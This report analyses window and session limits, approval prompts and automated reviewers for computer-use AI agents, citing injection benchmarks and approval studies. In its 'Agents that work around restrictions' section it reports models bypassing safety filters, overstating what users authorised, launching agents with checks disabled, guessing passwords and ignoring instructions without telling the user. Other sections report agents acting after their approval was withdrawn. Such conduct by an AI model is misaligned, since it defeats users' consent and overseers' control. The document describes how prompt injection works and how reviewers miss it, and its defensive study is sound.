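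The assumption of independence is reasonable for occasional slips, such as misread labels, but it fits prompt injection poorly, because once a model accepts an attacker's instructions, many of its later actions may be harmful. If the attack starts at a random moment, half the session remains on average, which is 150 actions in a 15-minute session and 50 in a 5-minute one. Many attacks need far fewer actions. For example, an agent working at the same pace can open a message, enter an address and send it in ten actions, or half a minute.

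Such an attack can continue after renewal. If the agent stays in the same conversation, the model still reads the injected text, and a new approval gives the attacker another 100 actions. A renewal that also started a fresh conversation would remove the text, but the agent would lose track of its work.

### What remains after a session ends

When a session expires, the helper blocks further actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones. In September, OpenWork told users that stopping a session left windows open and did not undo completed changes. A sent email stays sent, and an overwritten file can be recovered only if the app or a backup has kept the old version.

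Some changes an agent makes continue to have effects after its session ends. If the agent creates a rule that forwards incoming mail to an outside address, the mail service will keep applying the rule to every new message. Similarly, if the agent creates a shared link to a document, other people can still use the link to open the document after the agent has lost access.

Resetting a Cloud PC undoes more, since it removes programs and files that the agent left on the machine. It doesn't undo changes in online services, so the forwarding rule would remain. It also can't take back information that has left the machine, such as the screenshots that the helper sent to the model's provider during the session.

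Stopping an agent can also leave work half done. An agent that is moving appointments from one calendar to another may have deleted some from the first and not yet added them to the second. A user who presses Stop because something looks wrong then has to work out which changes the agent completed.

### Approvals that go stale before the action takes effect

A session check can also pass but be out of date by the time the agent acts. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) calls an action stale if a change on the screen has made it invalid by the time the agent sends it. An approval can go stale without any change on the screen. For example, a user might approve an action and then withdraw the approval after the agent has prepared it, but the action still goes ahead.

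Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 published security advisories about approvals in three agent products, all for flaws that the makers had since fixed. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the product did. One version of Claude Code, for example, let a user approve a plugin at a fixed version and then ran a newer version from a branch with the same name. In the other five, something changed after the approval. OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten since the user approved it, and in another case carried out a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy. The advisories show that the problem occurs in real products, but 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common it is.

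His remedy is to check authority at the moment of commit, the last point at which a system can withhold the effect. An approval for this exact effect must be in force at that moment, the facts behind it must still hold, any earlier steps must be complete, and the work must not have been cancelled.

A single approval has to meet all of these conditions. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves on to version 8, and the manager approves the change again for that version but then withdraws the second approval. A check that tests each condition separately would find a live approval (the first) and an approval for the current version (the second), and would allow the change even though no live approval covers version 8.

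Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models notice that they have lost permission. Five models worked through 18 tasks on local services and were told to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the test withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. In each run, the model received either no signal, a direct notice, or a tool for checking the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which the model completed the task without authority.

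| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the requests. The first column makes the models look worse than they are, since in many of those runs the model had no way to discover the change. In the more informative last column, GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs and almost always stopped, while Sonnet checked in only 12. A direct notice worked much better than a tool the model had to call unprompted.

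Even a model that obeys every notice can't stop an action if the approval for it ends after the model's last turn. LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, can pause before an action and wait for a person to approve it. In Santos-Grueiro's test, something relevant changed during that wait, and LangChain then carried out all 28 pending writes without checking again. With his check in place, the system refused all 28. In a smaller test, a publishing system that checked only the state of the document acted on an expired approval, while a version that also checked authority refused. The refusals follow from the design, because the check applies the same rule that defines an unauthorized action, but they show that the check can be built into existing software.

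For a desktop session, the equivalent rule is to compare the clock with the expiry time just before each click. If an agent sends a 50-click script at 14:59 and the session expires at 15:00, the clicks will continue past the limit unless the program running the script checks the time before each one. According to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), *Lingering Authority* similarly requires that a call allowed before a grant closed either take effect before the closure or be checked again when it does.

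The helper can't apply that second check to most of what happens after a click. If the agent presses Send while the laptop is offline, the mail program stores the message and delivers it when the connection returns, perhaps an hour after the session expired. The mail server accepts the message because the user is signed in, and it has no record of the agent's session. Santos-Grueiro's method requires the service that makes the change to perform the check, but ordinary mail servers and online shops can't query a helper to check whether its session is still open.

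*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) extends the check to agents that can reach the same result by several routes. The system issues a single-use ticket for one action through one route, and it checks the grant's expiry and the current state again at commit. If an agent prepares a change in a graphical dialog and then presents the ticket at the command line, the system cancels the ticket and makes the agent prepare the action again. The guarantee covers only routes registered in advance, and the reference version has 60 of them. A general desktop agent would need such a list for every app the user approves, and the list would be out of date whenever an app added a new way to save or send something.

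## What users approve and how carefully they do it

Window and session limits usually begin with a prompt asking the user to agree. How much this protects the user depends on what the prompt shows and how closely the user reads it.

### What a prompt can show

OpenWork's September prompt showed the app, task, window, mode and time limit, but it could not show what the agent would do in the window, because the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. A user who lets an agent into a mail program to find a flight confirmation can't know how many messages it will open or whether it will reply to any.

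The effects of those actions are even harder to show in advance. OpenWork warned that an agent with access to an app could still save files or send messages. If a link in an approved app opens an unapproved browser, Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the browser window but can't stop the link from opening. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, Claude can also use an approved app to change or delete files outside the folders the user has connected. Claude normally has to ask before permanently deleting a file, but this protection doesn't apply when it controls the screen.

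A prompt for each action can be more specific. Osaurus, a Mac app for running agents, shows a card with the app, the action, the control the agent will click and any text it will type. This would let a user catch a wrong address before the agent enters it. But the card describes the click rather than its result, and clicking "Submit" might save a draft or place an order.

Coding agents have a similar problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

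### Early evidence from Android

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined whether people read permission requests. Android phones then listed an app's permissions just before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones, without telling them the study was about security.

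In both groups, about 17% looked at the permissions. Of the 24 laboratory participants whose attention the researchers could classify, 10 didn't know the permission list existed. Another 10 knew about it but didn't look, and three of these said they used to read it but had stopped. Felt and colleagues suggested that these three had warning fatigue, since about 90% of apps showed a warning. When people have to approve many requests, researchers now call the same decline in attention approval fatigue.

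Users also had a poor understanding of what permissions allowed. Each survey respondent answered three questions about this, and only 3% got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, though, and about half the answers included at least one correct option. One common mistake came from a broad heading. Android listed the permission to place phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and 32% of respondents thought it let an app charge their credit card, while 35% knew that it allowed calls.

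A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. But Android users saw the permission list only once per app, whereas a coding agent can ask for approval hundreds of times in a session.

### What an acceptance rate shows

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a rise to 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them, though it accepts that most of the commands were probably safe.

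A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes an automated reviewer at OpenAI that approved 99.1% of the requests it received, even though it examined every one. If 5 requests in 1,000 are harmful, a user who refuses exactly those five accepts 99.5%, only half a percentage point less than a user who accepts everything without reading it.

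Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that they do object to some dialogs. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so we can't infer from the gap how many commands they should have refused.

Planting a dangerous request is a better test of how carefully users review prompts, because the right answer is known. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

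The low overall rate is strong evidence that people miss dangerous commands, although the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. The decline over a session is weaker evidence of fatigue, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the planted prompt at random, and testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic published the study to support a change in its product's default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

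### OpenWork removes its prompts

In September, OpenWork asked the user to approve every session. By 30 November, it showed "no additional chat or window approval prompts" once the user had turned on the macOS permissions, according to its guide.

OpenWork reduced its approval prompts gradually. According to its release notes, from version 0.18.65 some kinds of typing and app scripts no longer needed repeated approval once computer use was on in a chat, and the agent could move files and copy and paste without a prompt. Some users may still see prompts, because administrators could still require approval and the notes for version 0.18.67 still mention computer-use approvals for tasks started remotely. OpenWork doesn't give a reason for the change.

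OpenWork still captures only the selected window, which keeps the contents of other windows from the model's provider. But the agent can keep several apps open and move files between them, so users can't infer much from the capture limit about where it may act during a task.

Without the prompts, protection depends less on the user's consent than on how closely the user supervises the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how tired or busy they are.

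### Fewer broad grants or many narrow ones

The argument for narrow grants is that each mistaken approval does less harm. A user who wrongly approves a mail program allows everything the agent can do there until the session ends, rather than a single click. Even inattentive users stop some harm. In Anthropic's experiment, they caught about 14% of dangerous commands, none of which they would have seen under a single broad grant.

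The argument for broad grants is that people don't put up with constant prompts. As of June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules let any Python or Node script run, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Automatic approval appeared in 80 of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Users who turn prompts off because they are too frequent end up giving the agent broader access than a well-designed app approval would have.

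In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found the same tension among five commercial agents, including Codex and Claude Cowork. The products tended either to interrupt the user often or to leave the decision to an automated reviewer that the user had little ability to inspect or control.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested standing permission rules with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride or replying to an invitation. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve every action. A second group saw only the actions a model had flagged. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money,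 sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach blocked in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Model flags actions | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was working, and they usually said yes when prompted. They approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in their group this way, but still reported feeling in control.

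The approval rates are not fully comparable, because users with a "never" rule didn't see the prompts they would have refused. But the last column includes those automatic refusals, and the group still did worst. This is evidence against the idea that fewer prompts alone will make people read more carefully. However, Yan's simulation had no real consequences, and its four categories were so coarse that "ask" may often have been a sensible choice.

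The group asked to approve every action refused about 60% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. The session was also short, and overreach was common, at 7 actions in 18. The two studies differ too much to show which of these factors helped, but plain-language descriptions are the easiest to copy.

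Another compromise is to save prompts for actions that are hard to undo. Osaurus sorts actions into reading, navigating, editing and "consequential" ones, such as sending or buying. By default, the agent reads and navigates freely but has to ask before the other two. In the more permissive "Trusted" setting, it asks only about consequential actions. These can be hard to recognise. Osaurus always treats a button labelled "Send", "Delete" or "Purchase" as consequential, but a plain "OK" may count only as an edit, so an "OK" that confirms a payment could go through without a prompt in the "Trusted" setting.

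### Automated review in place of the user

Automated review uses a second model to decide whether an action should go ahead. In Claude Code's auto mode, this model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which could persuade the reviewing model to allow a bad action, and the content the agent has read, which may contain injected instructions. A fast first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reconsiders the flagged actions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

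OpenAI's version, Auto-review, reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions, of which 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the refusals, so the user had to handle only three.

The table shows how often the two companies' reviewers let harmful actions through in the companies' published tests. In an "overeager" action, the agent went further than the user wanted while trying to help.

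| Reviewer | Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 planted commands, as shown to the testers | 11% |
| Anthropic | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| OpenAI | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| OpenAI | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

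The testers missed 86% of the planted commands, and the automated reviewer missed far fewer. The 17% figure may be more relevant to everyday use because it comes from real mistakes, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the code's shared history.

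Automated review has to balance misses against false alarms too. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second pass cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Most of that resistance came from the models themselves, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any review. Review made a clearer difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review.

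An automated reviewer that refers difficult cases to the user still depends on the user's attention. In Yan's study, the model flagged all seven overreach actions, and users then approved 46% of them.

Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps, but its published data cover only Claude Code. Screen control is harder to review than shell commands, which at least partly describe what they will do. A reviewer can't tell what a click at (400, 300) will do without the screenshot. If the reviewer is shown nothing the agent has read, it can't see the screenshot. Sharing the screenshot also exposes the reviewer to any instructions an attacker has placed on the screen. Giving the reviewer the control's name from the accessibility tree would help, provided the app labels it accurately.

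Anthropic's guidance on screen control is not entirely consistent. Its Claude Code documentation says that Claude checks each action and flags possible prompt injection on the screen. Its Cowork safety guide warns that Claude clicks and types without the permission checks that apply to other tools. The guide recommends manual approval for sensitive accounts and for actions that are hard to undo, such as purchases and messages.

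## Which harms these limits prevent

Window and session limits work best against accidents. They stop part of what an attacker can do with injected text, and very little of what malicious software on the same machine can do. The table rates their protection against five harms, with ratings inferred from how the limits work, not from test results.

| Harm | Limit that acts | Model error | Prompt injection | Local compromise |
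|---|---|---|---|---|
| A click lands in another app | Check of the target before each input | Strong | Partial | None |
| The helper captures an unrelated window | Window-only capture, or hiding other apps | Strong | Partial | Slight |
| The agent reads instructions in a notification or background window | Window-only capture, or hiding other apps | Strong | Strong, for this route only | None |
| The agent keeps running with nobody watching | Expiry and idle pause | Partial | Slight | None |
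| Two agents share one pointer | Lock on screen control | Strong within one product | Slight | None |

### Clicks in the wrong app

Suppose an agent is filling in an expense form and misjudges the position of the "Next" button by 200 pixels. The click would land on a chat window beside the form and send a half-written message. A helper that enforces a window limit refuses the click because that point belongs to the chat app. The check depends only on where the click would land, so it works whether the model misread the screenshot or made a bad plan. It doesn't stop mistakes inside the form, such as pressing "Submit" instead of "Save draft".

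The same check also refuses clicks in other apps when injected text prompts them. But while an accidental click can land anywhere on the screen, an attacker can choose a goal that the approved app can carry out. How much an attacker can still do depends on the app, from almost nothing in a calculator to a great deal in a mail program.

Malicious software with its own Accessibility permission on the Mac can avoid the check by clicking in the chat window directly, without sending a request to the helper.

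The protection also depends on the user approving the right apps. According to Anthropic, Claude's command-line version doesn't yet have the list of forbidden apps that the desktop version offers, so no standing rule blocks an app that the user approves by mistake.

### Content from other windows

A payroll file may be open behind the spreadsheet that the agent is working on. If the helper captures only the spreadsheet, the salaries don't reach the model or its provider, but they might if it captures the whole screen. Anthropic relies partly on users to prevent this, advising them to close sensitive files and apps before Claude starts.

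Narrow capture also helps against injection, because a model can't leak what it has never received. Hostile text in the spreadsheet can't make the model copy salaries into a web form until the agent has opened the payroll file. The helper will block this extra step if the file opens in an app the user hasn't approved, but an app-level grant allows it if the file opens in the same spreadsheet app.

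Narrow capture gives little protection against local compromise. A malicious program with the Screen Recording permission can capture the payroll file directly. Narrow capture helps only if the program lacks that permission and steals the helper's screenshots instead, since those contain less.

Notifications can also show the model text that it mistakes for instructions. A chat banner reading "delete the old version when you can" might appear over part of the approved window. A colleague meant the message for the user, but a model that sees it in a screenshot could treat it as part of the task. A stranger who can message the user could put hostile text on the screen in the same way. A screenshot of only the approved window should leave out both messages, because the banner belongs to a different window.

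At most, a window limit can counter prompt injection by removing the injected text before the model has to judge whether to obey it. Hiding other apps gives less certain protection, because an app can post a notification while its windows are hidden, and Anthropic's guide to screen control doesn't explain how the helper treats other apps' notification banners.

If an attacker's program on the machine can edit the document in the approved window, it can insert the instructions there instead of using a banner. The helper, working as intended, will then capture them.

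### Agents that nobody is watching

Anthropic presents leaving the computer while Claude works as a normal way to use it, but sets some conditions that limit unattended use. The computer must stay awake with the Claude app open. In the command-line version, screen control works only in an interactive session, so a script can't start it through Claude Code's non-interactive mode. These conditions rule out some fully automatic uses, but an interactive session can still run with nobody present.

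A session time limit caps the number of times an agent can repeat a mistake. Suppose an agent misreads a confirmation page as an error and submits the same order every 20 seconds. It would place 45 orders in a 15-minute session, compared with 1,440 if left running for eight hours. The limit prevents most of the damage, but dozens of duplicate orders are still a serious problem.

A time limit does little to stop a prompt injection attack that needs only a few actions, but it does more against an attacker who keeps trying. An agent that reads new mail all night gives a sender many chances to find wording that works, with nobody there to notice the failures. If the session expires after 15 minutes, the sender gets no more chances until the user approves another session. An attacker who controls the helper can ignore the time limit.

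### Two agents and one pointer

Two agents that share a pointer can cause harm even when each chooses the right action. If their helpers send pointer movements and clicks as separate events, one agent may move the pointer to "Archive" just before the other moves it to "Delete". The first agent's click then deletes the message instead of archiving it.

Claude's lock prevents this between two Claude sessions. Anthropic doesn't say that other companies' agents respect the lock, so a user who runs Claude and Codex on the same desktop shouldn't rely on it. The lock also doesn't prevent conflicts between an agent and the user, who share the pointer when the agent takes over the screen. Claude's background mode reduces these conflicts because it doesn't use the pointer or keyboard, and it "generally waits" while the user is typing.

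The lock does little against prompt injection, because the session holding it may be the one following an attacker's instructions. Malicious software can also send clicks without taking the lock.

### How often injected instructions succeed

How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the model and on whether the attacker can revise a failed attack and try again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, has some of the newest figures. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, ran 1,804 attacks from its public competitions. They covered 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and screen control, with goals such as leaking private data, destroying files or making payments.

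In injection tests, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time overall against Fable 5.1. Screen control was the weakest area, at 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an overall rate of 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic chose to publish these results, but Gray Swan ran the tests. The Claude models had no safeguards designed specifically for injection.

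But the attacks in this benchmark are fixed, and a real attacker can change the wording after a failure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports a harder test of screen control. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, improved its attacks against the same 14 scenarios used in the test and made 200 attempts at each. The test compared the models with and without "probes", which inspect what the agent reads and flag likely injections before the model acts. The table shows results with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before acting.

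| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |

The measured risk for Opus 5 is concentrated in one of 14 scenarios. The average rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, all in that scenario, where roughly one attempt in 13 worked. A user whose task resembles it faces a much higher risk than the average suggests.

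These figures may also need revising. In a similar test on coding tasks, the July card reported an attack success rate of 0.56% against Opus 5, but Anthropic's September card reports 2.68%. The July test is harsher than most real attacks in one respect, because a real attacker can't usually practise on the exact task and risks detection with every attempt.

Even so, Claude models have improved a great deal since the start of the year. In February, according to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These last two rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the test was probably similar in size to the one in July, when Opus 5 failed in only one scenario. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the scenarios and the attacker may have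 changed.

Results for a wider range of models are much worse. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models as browser agents on 1,024 tasks. The original attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When the attacker could revise them, with up to 64 attempts per task, the rates rose to 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and 78.81% to 95.41% for the other five.

The study also separated attacks that change the agent's answer from attacks that change something in an application.

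| Model | Attacks on the answer | Attacks that change an application |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.57% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.43% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.00% | 59.45% |
| Kimi K2 | 97.00% | 91.41% |

A window limit can't stop an attack that changes the agent's answer, because the agent doesn't have to click anything. If a user asks which supplier is cheapest and a web page persuades the agent to name the wrong one, every check on the agent's clicks and keystrokes still passes. The user may then place the order themselves. Attacks on the answer were by far the more successful kind against the two strongest models.

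### Attacks that stay inside the approved window

A window limit can block an attack only if the hostile text or the harmful action lies outside the approved window. In the largest of these tests, a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models, both would usually have been inside. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 3.2% of roughly 272,000 attempts succeeded, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

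Eight of the competition's 41 scenarios involved screen control. The organisers built simple web interfaces, such as booking systems and approval workflows, and put the hostile text in sidebars, advertisements and other places an attacker might control. They also chose harmful actions closely related to the agent's task.

Limiting the agent to one window would probably have stopped few of these attacks, although the competition didn't test such a limit. If a user gives the agent access to the browser window that shows one of these approval workflows, the helper also captures the sidebar, because it is part of that window. If text in the sidebar leads the agent to approve the wrong request, the helper still sends the click, because it is on a real button in the permitted window.

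Most of the scenarios also required the agent to hide the attack in its final reply. A user who reads only that reply would have no reason to stop the agent or refuse the next session.

Attackers in the competition had the advantage of seeing the conversation so far and knowing the exact action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models were within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen. Their comparison of benchmarks shows that OS-Harm and WASP, both from 2025, already tested screen-controlling agents against injected text, but neither required the attack to stay hidden and neither receives regular updates. A fixed set of attacks becomes a less useful test as developers train newer models to resist them.

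None of these tests compares the same agent with and without a window or session limit. Anthropic's comparisons vary other safeguards. In its July test of browser use, for example, professional attackers' injections succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 with no safeguards and in 0.08% with auto mode. For Opus 5, the rate fell from 3.70% to zero. Controls outside the model can therefore greatly reduce the success rate of injections, but auto mode looks for suspicious content and dangerous actions wherever they occur, while a window limit checks only an action's target.

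By design, a correctly built helper will block a click outside the approved window, but no one has tested how many attacks need such a click. To measure this, researchers could run the same scenarios with the limit on and off. They could vary whether the hostile text is in the approved window or in the background, and whether the approved app can carry out the attacker's goal.

### Agents that work around restrictions

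Some harmful actions occur when a model knowingly gets around a restriction to finish the user's task, rather than through a mistake or an attack. Anthropic monitors its staff's use of new models for this behaviour. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, Claude Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started other agents with their permission checks switched off.

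Monitoring of Opus 5 found similar behaviour. When a service accidentally logged out an early version, the model tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. A nearly finished version used a command to fetch a web page despite clear instructions not to, and didn't tell the user. Its reasoning showed that it had noticed the rule and then justified making an exception.

A window limit in the helper has an advantage here over an instruction in the prompt, because the helper enforces the limit regardless of the model's output. But this helps only if the model has no way around the helper, such as the command Opus 5 used to fetch the page.

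Anthropic's rate covers all kinds of internal work, not just screen control, and it counts attempts to get around restrictions. It therefore doesn't show how often a computer-using agent clicks the wrong button, the error window limits handle best.

### How much access a task needs

Narrow permissions make sense only if an agent can finish its work with less access than the user has. Huang and colleagues found that their agents used only a small part of the files and system calls available to them, which suggests that this is often possible.

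The TClone system records which files, devices and system calls an application uses while a person operates it, then allows an agent using that application the same access. The agent doesn't write the list, so a compromised agent can't give itself more access. Someone editing a document rarely needs SSH keys or cloud credentials, and an agent doing the same work usually doesn't either.

The recordings of human use leave out automation tools that agents use and people don't, such as Python scripts and xdotool, a Linux program that sends simulated clicks and keystrokes. A list based only on these recordings would block those tools. Installing software and changing system settings also require irregular and sometimes privileged access, so Huang and colleagues leave those tasks to a separate policy. The footprint measurements all come from OSWorld's application tasks, which may be tidier than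 the work people give an agent on their own computers.

The study also measured files and system calls, not windows, and a window limit doesn't necessarily reduce either. If the approved app has an Open command, the agent can still reach every file the app can.

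## How effects pass beyond the approved window

When Claude clicks a link in an approved mail app, the link may open in Chrome, even if the user has never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it can't stop the link from opening.

The helper checks only that the click falls inside the mail window, then sends it. The mail app reads the address behind the link and asks the operating system to open it. The operating system starts the default browser, which requests the page and sends any cookies it holds for that site. The agent sends no input during these steps, so the helper has nothing to check. The operating system doesn't block the request either, because mail apps routinely open links.

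Hiding Chrome from Claude keeps the model from seeing the page, but the browser has already visited it. Loading some pages is enough to trigger an action, such as confirming an email address or ending a subscription. If the user is signed in, the site treats the visit as theirs.

The approved app runs with the user's full permissions. A window limit controls where the agent can click, but the app can still open files, use the network and start other programs.

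### The confused deputy

A program becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority leads it to use that authority for them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in a system directory because it recorded statistics there. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

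The code that wrote the output had been correct until the compiler received the extra permission, so Hardy did not blame it. Making the compiler refuse certain file names would not have worked well, since the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have had good reason to write there. Tymshare instead let the compiler specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The rule for opening a file contained 14 "ands" and "ors" when Hardy last wrote it down.

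Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and give permission to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not pass the compiler a capability for it. Hardy had feared that capabilities would fill the machine's storage. He reports that systems built on them were usually smaller than the alternatives, though he was describing his own company's product. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in a formal model that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different.

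When an agent uses a computer, both the model and the app can be deputies. The model has the user's permission to operate the mail app, and hostile text in a message may lead it to use that permission on the sender's behalf. The mail app has access to the user's account and carries out whatever action the model clicks on.

The mail app is in a worse position than Tymshare's compiler. The compiler had two separate sources of authority, so a change to the operating system could help it keep them apart. The mail app normally treats the agent's click as the user's own and has only the user's authority, so it can't act on that click with anything narrower.

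According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, prompt injection is best understood as exploiting an "inherently confusable deputy". The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the traditional fixes for confused deputies don't apply to language models. Tymshare's fix required the compiler to specify whose authority it was using for each file, but a model can't reliably identify whether a click follows from the user's request or from a sentence on a web page.

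### Routes out of the window

Apps often start other apps. An attachment opens in whichever program handles that type of file, and a calendar entry may open a video call. The helper can still stop the agent from operating the new app, so the effect is usually limited to what that app does when it opens. For example, an agent that opens a banking site by accident can't then make a payment there.

Shared files let one app affect another without starting it. If an agent saves a spreadsheet in a synchronised folder, another program uploads it and colleagues' computers download the new version. An accounting program might import the figures the next morning, after the agent's session has ended. The user can't see these later effects in the spreadsheet window.

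The product's record of the agent's work may also be incomplete. OpenAI warns that changes Codex makes through desktop apps may not appear in its review pane until the app saves them to disk and the project tracks them. A developer who checks only that pane could miss a change to an app setting or to a document outside the project.

The clipboard can also carry effects beyond the approved window. If the agent copies something in that window, the user may later paste it somewhere else without noticing that the clipboard's contents have changed. Anthropic's Claude Code has a separate clipboard permission, but it doesn't control where the contents go afterwards.

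Some apps can run code or manage files, which is why Claude shows extra warnings for terminals and Finder. Many less obvious apps can do some of the same things. Spreadsheets can run macros, design programs can run plug-ins, and database tools can change thousands of records with one command. A user who approves such an app can't list everything the agent might do through it.

Claude Code can operate an app that it has just written. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to build a Mac app, launch it and click through every control to test it. This is convenient, but the developer can tell very little about the app's behaviour from its name in the approval prompt, because Claude wrote the code moments earlier.

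With online services, the window is on the user's computer but the change happens on a server. An approved chat app can send messages to any of the user's contacts, and a hosting company's control panel can delete a customer's website. The service checks what the account may do. An employer may have given the account broad powers because it trusts the employee, without considering that an agent might also use the account.

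The agent may also have tools that don't use the screen, such as connectors. Suppose a user blocks the desktop mail app but leaves a Gmail connector on. Anthropic doesn't say that the blocklist covers connectors to the same account, so Claude might still be able to read or send mail if the connector's permissions allow it.

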